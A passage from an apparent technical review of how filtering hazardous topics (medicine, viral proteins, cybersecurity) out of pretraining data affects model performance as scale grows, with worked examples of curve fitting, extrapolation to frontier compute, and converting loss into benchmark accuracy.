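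Maiwald and colleagues found that the gap in loss on viral proteins grew with each step up in model size. A growing gap in nats normally implies a growing slowdown, so this is fairly strong evidence that the pattern extends beyond text. At 650 million parameters, the average gap was 0.10 nats for the narrowest filter and 0.16 for the broadest. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, so most of the effect came from a small part of the removed data. However, the benefit of filtering broadly grew with model size.

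Maiwald and colleagues also found that the gap widened during training. It grew at every checkpoint at 650 million parameters, and the trend was the same at 3 billion. They stopped after 150,000 steps, whereas the original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000, so a full-length run would probably have shown a larger gap. Held and colleagues, by contrast, found that training a model of fixed size on more tokens barely changed its relative performance across English varieties. Removing a subject from the data may have a different effect from including less of it.

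In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss increase among families with at least 20 test sequences. Yet it made up only 3% of the viral sequences that the filter removed. The unfiltered model predicted these proteins unusually well, with a loss of 1.05 nats compared with 1.64 for the next best family, so filtering could raise the loss further. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern across families: those that the unfiltered model predicted better tended to show a larger drop in performance after filtering.

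This makes the average a poor guide to hazard. The filter's effect on language modelling was largest for human-infecting viruses that are not on biosecurity control lists. A developer who saw only the average would not know that the filter affected the model's predictions for listed pathogens much less. The gap for listed pathogens might widen if larger unfiltered models learn those families better, but the trend for Retroviridae is not evidence that they will.

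The narrower filters also had little effect outside the families they removed. At 650 million parameters, models trained without human-infecting viruses did about as well as unfiltered models on most other viral families. This helps a developer who wants to remove a few dangerous families and keep the rest, but if the developer omits a dangerous family by mistake, removing its relatives does little to lower the model's performance on it.

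### Why the unfiltered family pulls ahead

In each study where the gap widened, both the filtered and unfiltered families can keep improving on the forget domain, but the unfiltered family improves faster. Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent for the filtered families, and Maiwald and colleagues saw the same divergence in their loss curves.

Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation. A small model spends most of its capacity on general features of language, which it can learn equally well from text about cooking or nuclear physics, so a small unfiltered model gains little from the forget-domain text. A larger model has already learned most of those features, and more of its further improvement on nuclear physics papers has to come from knowledge of nuclear physics, for which the filtered model has no source.

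They offer this as speculation and did not test it directly. It fits the protein results, where removing a viral family mostly harmed predictions for that family. It also implies that small models may show almost no gap because they have learned almost nothing specific, so they could be a poor basis for estimating the trend.

This explanation assumes that the filtered corpus contains no usable knowledge of the forget domain, so the trend could change if some leaks through. None of the four studies used models large enough to test whether leakage matters more at much larger scales.

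### Exam answers and other tests of knowledge

Glarou and Jaggi also measured task loss, the average negative log-probability per token, in nats, that a model assigns to the correct answer when given a benchmark question without a list of options. This gives a usable signal from models too weak to choose correct answers reliably. Their medical figure averages four sets of questions, and their biology figure uses biology questions from MMLU. The table gives the rise in task loss compared with the unfiltered model of the same size.

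| Parameters | Document filter, medicine | Document filter, biology | Token filter, medicine | Token filter, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +2.39 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | +2.47 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +2.61 | +0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 | +0.44 | +3.04 | +1.01 |

With document filtering, the rise in loss on medicine has no clear trend. A rise of 1.39 nats means that the filtered model gives each token of the correct answer about a quarter of the probability that the unfiltered model does. This is much larger than the 0.2-nat rise on PubMed articles, probably because medical answers contain fewer of the ordinary words that lower the average in an article.

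The slowdown from filtering can grow even when the loss gap in nats stays nearly flat. The gap shrank by about 9% from the smallest model to the largest. Under pure power laws, the loss ratio and the slowdown both grew if the unfiltered model's task loss fell by more than 9%. That seems likely with 83 times the compute, but Glarou and Jaggi list only the differences between models, not the underlying losses, so the gap can't be converted into a slowdown.

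With token filtering, the rise grew from 2.39 to 2.61 nats over the first three rungs, where the filter always hid 15% of tokens. It jumped to 3.04 at the last rung, but the filter there hid 20%, so it is harder to tell how much of the jump is due to scale. Glarou and Jaggi made the filter stricter to keep general performance comparable across sizes. Performance on biology also worsened at that rung, as one would expect from a filter that hides more text.

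The growth over the first three rungs is modest, at 0.22 nats. The figures in the table average four checkpoints from the end of training, and using only the final checkpoint changes the medical figures by up to 0.07 nats. The growth is about three times that, but without repeated pretraining runs it is hard to know how much of it is due to chance.

Rathi and Radford's exam results come only from the largest model size, so they add little evidence about the trend. Their open-ended questions better show what the filtered models had lost. They trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to chat, asked them common medical questions, and used another language model to grade the answers. Token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of at least 10, while document filtering reduced it less.

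One question was how adults usually get botulism. The document-filtered model attributed it to contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria. A token-filtered model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Neither answer was fully correct, but the document-filtered model had kept the general idea, which an exam score near chance might not reveal.

In the first of two protein tests that went beyond filling in hidden amino acids, Maiwald and colleagues compared the predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. They scored the models by rank correlation, where 1 means that a model puts the mutations in exactly the measured order. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196. The model trained without viral proteins gained 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins,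 it gained 99% as much as the unfiltered model.

This share is useful for describing a gap because it shows how much of the benefit of scale remains despite filtering. Here it was roughly a third, but the interval is wide, so the true share could be much lower or higher. The loss was clear only at the two largest sizes, and at 3 billion parameters Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a drop only for Retroviridae. For Orthomyxoviridae, the influenza family, the score fell by just 0.018.

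The second test was to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Precision on viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters, 1.7 at 650 million and 2.8 at 3 billion. The effect is small, but it grows with model size, as the loss gap does.

### What the filters cost elsewhere

The filtered models' performance losses outside the forget domain were mostly small, so the widening gap is not mainly due to a general loss of ability. The size of these losses depended on how close the tested material was to the forget domain.

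Filtering the protein models' data did the least harm to performance outside the filtered domain. It changed loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats at any size, while the gaps on viral proteins were 0.10 to 0.16 nats at 650 million parameters. At the two largest sizes, the filtered models predicted contacts in non-viral proteins slightly better than the unfiltered ones. The models evidently needed very little viral data to learn about other proteins, which makes this an easy case for a filter.

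Roland and colleagues' filtered models also performed about as well as the unfiltered ones on general text and virology at all sizes. At 800 million parameters, the average compute ratio on general text was 0.99. Virology has little to do with Lisp or nuclear physics, so although the virology result shows that the filter did no general damage, it is not a demanding test of whether a filter can remove one subject without harming a closely related one.

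Medicine and biology provide that test, and filtering hurt performance more there. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly reduced accuracy on biology questions and had no effect on more distant subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, biology task loss rose by 0.30 to 0.49 nats with document filtering and by 0.61 to 1.01 nats with token filtering. At 521 million parameters, the token-filtered model gave each token of a correct biology answer about half the probability that the unfiltered model did. Similar losses may not have shown up in Rathi and Radford's accuracy scores because small models answer many biology questions wrongly even without filtering.

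Filtering affected loss on general text far less. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models had a loss 0.02 to 0.03 nats lower than the unfiltered models, presumably because more of their training was on general text. The token-filtered models had a loss 0.02 to 0.03 nats higher than the unfiltered models at the first three rungs and 0.06 nats higher at the last.

Dividing the medical rise by the biology rise gives a rough measure of how selective each filter was. From the smallest model to the largest, the ratio is 2.8, 4.1, 3.4 and 2.9 for document filtering and 3.0, 4.0, 3.6 and 3.0 for token filtering. Neither filter became more selective with scale, and the two were almost equally selective at each size. The biology score rests on only 454 questions, so the variation across sizes may be noise.

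This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering is the more precise method. They compared the filters at 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of tokens, and the token filter left biology loss lower at equal medical loss. Glarou and Jaggi used filters that were not equally strong on medicine, and they tested models on exam questions instead of articles. Both results can be right, but they do not support a claim that scale makes it easier to separate a hazardous subject from related ones.

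### Restoring the lost knowledge

The studies disagree on whether larger models need more or less fine-tuning to restore the lost knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that the amount needed fell as a share of pretraining as models grew, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose even as a share. Roland and colleagues found that a fixed amount of fine-tuning restored less in larger models. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, the amount needed fell from 0.13 million tokens for the smallest model to 0.10 million for the largest after document filtering, but rose from 0.16 million to 0.23 million after token filtering.

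### The trends side by side

The largest filtered language model in these studies, Roland and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter model, used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Projecting from that model to 10^26 FLOP means extrapolating by a factor of about 34,000, or 4.5 orders of magnitude, compared with 5.4 from Rathi and Radford's largest model. The protein models used slightly more compute, but their losses can't be used to extend a curve for text.

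The four studies are also not all independent of one another. Glarou and Jaggi deliberately followed Rathi and Radford's design, so a peculiarity of medical text in FineWeb-Edu would affect both. More independent support for a widening gap comes from Roland and colleagues' work on other subjects and from the protein models. The compute ranges in the table are approximate.

| Study | Sizes and training compute (FLOP) | Forget domain | Unit | Trend with size |
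|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion; 4 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^20 | Medicine | Compute slowdown | Widens for document and token filtering |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion; 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^21 | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code | Compute ratio | Widens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter | 113 million to 1.03 billion; 1.5 × 10^18 to 1.3 × 10^20 | Medicine | Difference in task loss (nats) | Roughly flat |
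| Glarou and Jaggi, token filter | Same as above | Medicine | Difference in task loss (nats) | Widens, but with a stricter filter at the largest size |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion; 1.5 × 10^19 to 6 × 10^21 | Viral proteins | Difference in loss (nats) | Widens, mostly because of one virus family |

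## Fitting the loss curves and projecting them to frontier compute

The paired studies stop between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, so any figure for frontier compute comes from a curve fitted to their results. Curves that agree closely at every compute level tested can give slowdowns at 10^26 FLOP that differ by a factor of ten or more, so anyone making a projection needs to state which curve they used and why.

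### The procedure

1. Choose the rungs. In a study of how far experiments on tiny models can be trusted, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that a few well-separated sizes are more informative than many similar ones. Small rungs are also cheap to repeat: one run at a billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs at 134 million.
2. Train a pair on each rung, with the same random starting values and, as far as the filter allows, the same order of documents.
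3. Measure both models' loss on the same cleaned forget-domain text.
4. Fit a curve to each family, or a single curve to the gap.
5. Extend the curves to 10^26 FLOP and read off the difference in nats and the slowdown.
6. Attach an interval. The usual method is to resample the runs, refit the curves many times and record how much the projections vary. This captures random noise but takes the type of curve for granted, so the whole exercise has to be repeated with other plausible curves.

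### Several curves through the same rungs

Three types of curve are common candidates:

- **Pure power law:** L = A × C^(−a), with two numbers to fit.
- **Power law with a floor:** L = E + A × C^(−a), with three.
- **Broken power law:** the exponent is a₁ up to some compute C₀ and a₂ beyond it, which makes four.

A broken power law can pass exactly through four rungs, so four rungs cannot test it. Seven leave only three spare measurements.

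The invented pair of families used earlier shows how much the choice matters. Suppose researchers measured both families' losses on rungs from 4 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^20 FLOP, the range of Rathi and Radford's models. The curves in the first four rows of the table match the invented losses exactly at both ends of that range and differ from them by at most 0.033 nats in between. A least-squares fit would roughly halve that maximum difference. If each measured loss had a random error of about 0.02 nats, researchers could not reliably tell these curves apart with six rungs.

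| Curves | Unfiltered loss at 10^26 FLOP | Filtered loss at 10^26 FLOP | Difference (nats) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floors | 1.16 | 2.19 | 1.03 | 39,000 |
| Unfiltered floor of 1 nat, no filtered floor | 1.47 | 2.19 | 0.72 | 29,000 |
| Shared floor of 1 nat | 1.47 | 2.29 | 0.82 | 73,000 |
| Unfiltered floor of 1 nat, filtered floor of 2 | 1.47 | 2.49 | 1.02 | 360,000 |
| No floors, filtered exponent doubles at 10^22 FLOP | 1.16 | 1.66 | 0.50 | 390 |

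The first four slowdowns span a factor of 12. The last row matches the first on every rung because its break comes after the largest rung, yet its slowdown is a hundred times smaller. Even a careful fit cannot rule out such a break. Rathi and Radford warn of "U-shaped" scaling, in which the filter works better up to some size and then worse.

Researchers sometimes choose the type of curve for convenience. Roland and colleagues left the floor out of their learning curves so that every loss, however low, would correspond to some number of training steps. That is reasonable for converting losses to steps within the measured range, but it is not evidence that the floor is zero.

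One recent experiment suggests a specific way for the trend to bend. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games, web text and other sequences, but removed some or all of the training signal for a chosen skill, such as responding to check. The text itself stayed in place. They compared models with the same background loss, meaning the loss on everything except the removed targets. For a model that keeps a share f of the skill's targets, their formula gives the change in the log odds of a correct prediction:

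change = ln[(f + τ) / (1 + τ)]

Here τ measures how much of the skill models learn from the rest of the corpus, relative to what they learn from the skill's own targets. In the chess models it fell from about 0.155 to about 0.0145 as background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats. Over that range, the formula's gap grows from 2.0 to 4.2 units of log odds with no targets kept, and it has no upper limit. With 10% kept, the gap grows from 1.5 to 2.2 and cannot exceed 2.3. A straight line fitted to the early part of the 10% curve would therefore overestimate later growth.

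The formula worked without fitted numbers for chess and for the capitals of countries in a 7-billion-parameter model. It was less accurate on six other skills, with errors of 0.26 to 1.7 units, so its exact shape may not hold for medicine or virology. But it still gives a reason to expect an imperfect filter's gap to level off.

### Shared and separate floors

The most consequential choice in the table is whether the two families have the same floor. With a shared floor, the floors cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other:

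filtered loss − unfiltered loss = B × C^(−b) − A × C^(−a)

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap in nats must eventually close, even if the slowdown keeps growing. In the shared-floor example, the gap peaks at 0.86 nats near 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP and has begun to shrink by 10^26. But it does not fall to 0.1 nats until about 10^52 FLOP, far more compute than any foreseeable computer could supply.

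If the filtered family has a higher floor, the gap never closes but approaches the difference between the floors, which is 1 nat in the example. The higher floor also limits what the filtered family can achieve on the forget domain. The unfiltered family reaches the filtered family's floor of 2 nats at about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so no filtered model will match an unfiltered model trained with more compute than that. Developers would like to promise such a limit, but it depends entirely on the filtered family's floor, which the rungs barely constrain.

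Lourie and colleagues show how weak that constraint is. They made independent fits, each using 128 runs at each of four model sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied greatly, and projections to large enough scales depended on little else. The choice between separate and shared floors also changed the outcome of a comparison between two versions of the transformer, the standard language-model architecture, that differ in where they place normalisation layers. The version that did worse at every tested scale was projected to overtake the other eventually if each had its own floor, but to stay behind if they shared one.

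Since the fit cannot settle the matter, the case for either floor has to come from how models learn. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, offer a simple theory that helps here. They treat language as a long list of independent patterns, from common to rare. The loss above the floor is the total frequency of the patterns that the model has not learned, and when data is the bottleneck, the chance that pattern k is still unlearned after D samples is

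(1 − p_k)^D

where p_k is the pattern's frequency. They do not discuss hazard filters, but the extension is straightforward. If a filter removes every instance of a pattern, the pattern's frequency in training is zero and the model never learns it. The evaluation text still contains it, so the filtered family's floor rises. If the filter misses some instances, the frequency is low but positive, and with enough data the model learns the pattern after all. The floors are then the same.

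Real patterns are not independent, which weakens the argument for a higher floor. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which no check occurred. When a check first arose in a new game, these models ranked the move actually played as the top legal reply in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all the data. The filtered models had learned much of the skill from related positions. An arbitrary fact, such as the name of a bacterium, is presumably harder to infer than a rule of chess. A forget domain contains both kinds of knowledge, so its floor may rise by less than one would expect from the removed text.

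### What data quality does to the curve

A study of ordinary data cleaning gives further reason not to assume that only one part of the curve changes. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models, with up to 8 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, on 23 versions of a web corpus. Some versions had duplicates, garbled text or offensive pages removed, and others were rewritten by a language model. They fitted a scaling law with a term for model size, a term for data and a floor. The interventions changed the exponents, coefficients and floor together.

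Ardalani and colleagues applied filters one after another. The data exponent rose when they removed offensive pages, fell when they removed garbled text and pages with few important links, and rose again when they removed duplicates. The ranking of the datasets also depended on scale, so the best dataset for small models could be a poor choice for large ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) likewise finds that a language model can do best with no quality filter.

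Part of this movement may come from the fitting. Across the cleaning filters, each exponent rose and fell with its own coefficient, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.96. This is typical when a steeper curve that starts higher fits the same points almost as well as a shallower one that starts lower. The floors look even less certain, because Ardalani and colleagues plot them on an axis that runs down to 10^−45 nats, which is effectively zero.

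The fitted numbers also depended on the evaluation text. Rankings of the cleaning filters were only moderately similar across validation sets, with average rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.46 depending on the part of the scaling law. A loss floor measured on PubMed articles is therefore weak evidence about the floor on clinical notes or exam questions.

A quality filter is meant to improve performance on the evaluation text, whereas a hazard filter removes the subject that the evaluation covers. Zou and colleagues suggest that pruning rare patterns makes loss fall faster with data, but they assume that the pruned patterns are also absent from the evaluation text. Evaluation text from the forget domain does contain them, so the paired studies do not contradict the theory when they find the opposite result, a smaller exponent after filtering.

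### How a small error in the slope grows

Even with the right type of curve, random error grows with distance. If the slope of the slowdown line on logarithmic axes is wrong by 0.1, then after 5.4 further powers of ten the slowdown is wrong by a factor of

10^(0.1 × 5.4) ≈ 3.5

For the invented pair, a slope of 0.4 instead of 0.5 would lower the projection at 10^26 FLOP from 39,000 to about 11,000, and a slope of 0.6 would raise it to about 137,000. The largest model of Roland and colleagues is 4.5 powers of ten below 10^26 FLOP, so the same error in slope would change a projection from that model by a factor of 2.8.

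These factors assume that the slowdown on the largest rung is exactly right. But a fitted line pivots near the middle of its rungs, which for Rathi and Radford's sizes is about 6.9 powers of ten below 10^26 FLOP. At that distance, an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the projected slowdown by a factor of nearly 5.

An error of this size is realistic. Suppose each loss is near 3 nats with an independent random error of 0.02 nats, the unfiltered exponent is known to be 0.06, and the slowdown is calculated from the ratio of the two losses. Each slowdown is then uncertain by about 17%. With six model sizes taken from Rathi and Radford, the 95% interval for the slope is about ±0.075, and the projection at 10^26 FLOP is uncertain by a factor of 3.3 in each direction.

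The slowdown clearly grows over the measured range, with a slope of 0.5 ± 0.075, but its size at 10^26 FLOP is much less certain. The interval there runs from about 12,000 to 130,000, before allowing for any doubt about the floor or a later break in the trend.

### Why pairing helps, and what it cannot remove

Much of the error in a loss is common to both models on a rung. Unusually difficult articles in the evaluation set raise both losses, and an unlucky set of starting values or an awkward order of documents may do the same. Subtracting one loss from the other removes this shared part. If σ is the random error in each loss and ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the error in the difference is

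σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

If each loss has a standard deviation of σ = 0.02 nats, the difference between the filtered and unfiltered losses has a standard deviation of 0.028 nats when their errors are independent and 0.013 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. That correlation narrows the interval for the slope from ±0.075 to about ±0.033 and reduces the uncertainty at 10^26 FLOP from a factor of 3.3 to 1.7. Fitting the two families separately and treating their errors as independent would lose this precision, so it is better to fit the difference or the ratio directly, or to resample whole pairs.

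The error bars in published studies often cover only part of the noise. Maiwald and colleagues calculate theirs from paired differences across thousands of test proteins. These error bars show that the gap between two particular models is real, but with one run per model, they cannot show how much retraining both models would change the gap. The intervals of Roland and colleagues cover variation from repeated training of the filtered models below 2 billion parameters, but leave out uncertainty in the unfiltered reference.

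When each model is trained with only one seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, a lucky run at the end of the range has a large effect on the slope, though the direction of the error is unpredictable. Under the assumptions above, if the unfiltered model's loss on the largest rung came out 0.03 nats too low by chance, the projected slowdown at 10^26 FLOP would rise by about 40%. The largest rungs are also the most expensive to repeat. In Marosi and Antal's 7-billion-parameter models, the measured effect of keeping 30% of the capital-city targets differed between two seeds by 0.31 units of log odds, more than twice the error of their formula.

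Small models are especially sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When Lourie and colleagues tried random settings at 4 million parameters, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result for that size, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could not recover a usable scaling law from 4 or 16 settings per size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Reusing the unfiltered models' settings may therefore hurt the filtered models most at the smallest sizes, which would understate how much the gap grows with scale. If those settings instead become less suitable as the filtered models grow, the mismatch itself would widen the gap.

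The natural remedy is to tune each family separately for general performance, as a developer would, and never for forget-domain loss. Rathi and Radford list one learning rate and one weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) per model size, with no separate values for filtered models. Roland and colleagues fitted their rules for learning rate and batch size on models with 50 to 400 million parameters, then applied them to models with up to 5 billion. Both choices are reasonable, but with either one, tuning could still affect the slope.

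**A fixed token budget.** The budget that Maiwald and colleagues used for every protein model makes the floor hard to identify. A standard law for loss has one term for the number of parameters N and one for the number of tokens D:

L = E + A × N^(−p) + B × D^(−q)

When D is fixed, the last term is the same on every rung, so fitting a curve against model size cannot separate it from the floor. If filtering makes this term larger, the filtered family will appear to have a higher floor even if more data would close the gap. A fixed-budget study therefore cannot establish that a gap is permanent.

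### Training past 20 tokens per parameter

Developers often train models on far more text than the compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. A projection based on the 20-token rule doesn't describe models trained this way.

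With r tokens per parameter, the compute rule gives N = √(C/(6r)) and D = √(Cr/6). As long as r stays constant, both still grow with the square root of compute. If the exponents p and q are also similar, the slope measured at 20 tokens per parameter roughly applies to a model family trained at 2,000, but the height of the curve changes. If r rises from one generation of models to the next, the slope changes as well.

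At fixed compute, going from 20 to 2,000 tokens per parameter means a tenth of the parameters and ten times the tokens. With a data exponent q of 0.3, this halves the last term of the loss formula. Over-training therefore narrows the gap if filtering mainly enlarges that term, but it does not reduce any part of the gap that comes from a higher floor. The measurements do not show which effect of filtering is larger. In the protein models, which trained on far more than 20 amino acids per parameter, the gap kept growing during training, whereas it should have shrunk if filtering mainly enlarged the last term.

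The filtered and unfiltered families also need the same ratio of tokens to parameters. An over-trained model needs more compute than a compute-optimal one to reach the same loss, even without a filter, so comparing an over-trained filtered model with a compute-optimal unfiltered family would count this inefficiency as part of the filter's slowdown. The compute-optimal ratio may itself differ between the two families, since Ardalani and colleagues found that data cleaning could move it by orders of magnitude.

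Plotting a skill against background loss instead of compute might avoid some of these problems. Marosi and Antal did this for chess models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters. Keeping only 10% of the check targets delayed the skill by 0.29 to 0.49 nats of background loss, and the delay changed by at most 0.03 nats for each tenfold increase in size. If hazard filters behave similarly, a small over-trained model and a large compute-optimal one would show about the same deficit at equal general loss. A developer could then project the gap from the frontier model's general loss, which developers already measure. No one has yet shown this for a hazard filter at scale.

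### Back-testing the projection

Checking a projection to 10^26 FLOP directly requires training both the filtered and unfiltered models at that scale, but researchers can back-test the method on smaller pairs. They fit the curves to every pair except the largest, then predict the losses of the two withheld models and the gap between them. They should fix the type of curve and the interval before looking at the withheld models' results.

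Failing such a test is a serious problem for a projection, but passing it is less informative. Rathi and Radford's largest model used about three times the compute of their second largest, so withholding it would test a projection over only half an order of magnitude, while the real projection covers 5.4 orders of magnitude. The test also wouldn't identify the right curve. When a pure power law and a power law with a floor of 1 nat are fitted to the invented unfiltered family without its largest model, their predictions for that model differ by only 0.017 nats. Withholding the two or three largest models is a harder test, but it leaves fewer points to fit.

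*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example from outside filtering. It compares standard models with models that grow during training by copying a block of their layers partway through. The standard models correspond to filtered ones because they need more compute to reach the same loss, and the ratio of compute between the two families is equivalent to a slowdown.

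Both families were trained with 10^18 to about 10^20 FLOP, and a loss floor estimated from the standard family was used for both. On educational web text, the fitted curves gave the standard family a disadvantage of 1.6 times at 10^20 FLOP and a projected 2.7 times at 10^25. A grown model with 7.4 billion parameters was then trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the largest compute in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast.

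This supports the fitted curve for grown models, but it does not test the gap, because Chen and colleagues trained no standard model at that size. Their estimate of a 1.8-fold advantage at that compute relies on extrapolating the standard family's curve. An error of 0.03 nats also corresponds to about 35% more or less compute, assuming an exponent of 0.1 and 1 nat of loss above the floor, whereas the predicted advantage grew by only about 12% between 10^20 FLOP and the test run. The result is consistent with a growing advantage, but measuring the growth would have required a second large run.

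The projected trend is also shallow. It rises from 1.6 to 2.7 over five powers of ten, a slope of about 0.045, so an error of 0.05 could erase it. Tuning alone can have this kind of effect. When Chen and colleagues gave one variant the standard model's settings, its loss rose by only 0.008 nats at one size, yet its advantage in exponent disappeared. Such errors are much less likely to change the direction of the trend in filter studies with slopes near 0.5, but assuming a shared floor is riskier in those studies. Chen and colleagues changed the architecture and kept the data the same, which makes a shared floor plausible, while a filter removes information that the model may have no other way to learn.

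None of the four paired filtering studies appears to have published a comparable test, in which researchers forecast the losses of a filtered and an unfiltered model beyond the fitted range and then trained both. Roland and colleagues say they have not verified whether their trends continue at frontier scale. Their six smaller pairs of models could be used to predict the losses of their 5-billion-parameter pair. But they switched to mixed batches at 5 billion parameters, which could make the forecast wrong even if the scaling law held.

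Marosi and Antal's work is the closest thing to a back-test in this area. They measured how removing training targets delays a skill in web-text models from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, then predicted the delay for six skills in 7-billion-parameter models. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.058 nats of background loss. In chess, measurements on models of up to 431 million parameters also predicted the results at 1.28 and 3 billion.

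The test extrapolates over a smaller range of compute than the model sizes suggest. The 7-billion-parameter models trained on only about 4 billion tokens, so their compute was near 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, below that of Rathi and Radford's largest model. Each prediction also added the expected delay to the learning curve of a large model that had kept all the targets for the skill. A frontier developer that has trained only a filtered model has no such curve, and would have to forecast the unfiltered models' curve as well as the gap.

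## From loss to hazard-benchmark accuracy

Developers and regulators usually judge hazardous knowledge by test scores, so forecasters have to convert projected loss into projected accuracy. The conversion requires a second fitted curve, which is flat at both ends, so the accuracy gap can shrink while the compute slowdown keeps growing. The usual method also assumes that a filtered and an unfiltered model with the same loss get the same score, an assumption that paired studies have hardly tested.

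### The two-step forecast

Extrapolating accuracy directly from compute works badly, because small models score at chance and their scores don't show when larger models will start to do better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, instead predicts accuracy in two steps, using task loss on the correct answers. Meta's researchers first fitted this loss against compute for small compute-optimal models and extrapolated to their largest model. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. Fitting the second curve requires some models that score well above chance, so they added models from the older Llama 2 family, which had a different training data mix and tokenizer. They demonstrated the method on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

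Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, made the method cheaper and tested it on eight benchmarks. They trained 16 small models: four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the compute-optimal amount of text. For the first step they used a scaling law with separate terms for parameters and tokens. Their curve for the second step can be written as

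accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) × logistic((L₀ − L) / w)

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), L is the task loss, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and w sets how gradual the rise is. They fitted it to about 1,400 checkpoints and added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, because on some tasks the small models never came near the ceiling. For MMLU the fitted curve runs from 26%, about what guessing earns on four-option questions, towards 100%. Its midpoint is at 0.62 bits per byte.

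Bhagia and colleagues then forecast the scores of two much larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training all the small models took less than 1% of the compute used to train these two. The forecasts missed by 0.6 and 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, but by 10.4 and 11.1 on ARC-Challenge. The average miss over all eight benchmarks was about 4 points, compared with more than 30 when the researchers skipped task loss and predicted accuracy in a single step.

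These results depend on the question format. In the main experiments, the model scored the text of each answer separately, and the answer with the lowest loss counted as its choice. In the more familiar format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. Small models pick letters roughly at random, so their scores give no S-curve to fit. To forecast scores in that format, Bhagia and colleagues used checkpoints from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter run and the first quarter of the 13-billion-parameter run. A developer training a filtered frontier model could do the same for that model, but would have no checkpoints for an unfiltered version that nobody is training.

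### Small gaps at both ends of the curve

To see what the S-curve does to a gap, suppose that the losses of the invented pair are task losses on a four-option hazard benchmark, and that both families follow

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × logistic((2.2 − loss) / 0.2)

| Compute (FLOP) | Unfiltered accuracy | Filtered accuracy | Gap (points) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 25.1% | 25.0% | 0 | 4 |
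| 4 × 10^20 | 42.2% | 25.6% | 17 | 79 |
| 10^22 | 78.8% | 27.4% | 51 | 390 |
| 10^24 | 97.5% | 38.1% | 59 | 3,900 |
| 10^26 | 99.6% | 63.7% | 36 | 39,000 |
| 10^28 | 99.9% | 86.1% | 14 | 390,000 |

The accuracy gap peaks at about 62 points near 2 × 10^23 FLOP and then shrinks, although the slowdown keeps rising. The gap is small at 10^18 FLOP because both models score near chance, and at 10^28 because both answer most questions correctly. It widens over the rungs up to 4 × 10^20 and narrows over the last three rows, so a researcher who saw only one of these ranges would miss the reversal.

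The closing gap is more than an artefact of the scale, because at 10^28 FLOP the filtered model answers 86% of the questions correctly. If the benchmark is a fair sample of hazardous knowledge, the filter has by then failed to keep most of that knowledge out of the model, despite a 390,000-fold slowdown.

The S-curve also magnifies errors in the projected loss, but only for a model near the middle of the curve. An error of 0.1 nats moves the score by about 9 points at the midpoint and barely changes it at either end. The invented filtered model is almost exactly at the midpoint at 10^26 FLOP. Applying the same S-curve to the previous section's five sets of loss curves, which could not be distinguished using the rungs, gives a projected accuracy gap of 4 to 59 points at 10^26 FLOP.

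### Whether both families share one curve

The invented example uses the same S-curve for both families. In practice, a forecaster may convert twice, first from loss on ordinary text to task loss and then from task loss to accuracy, and filtering could change either conversion.

There is good evidence on the conversion from text loss to task loss. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, collected over 6,000 checkpoints of models that differed in training data, architecture, size, tokenizer and optimizer settings. For each set-up they plotted loss on benchmark answers against loss on general text and fitted a shifted power law:

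task loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

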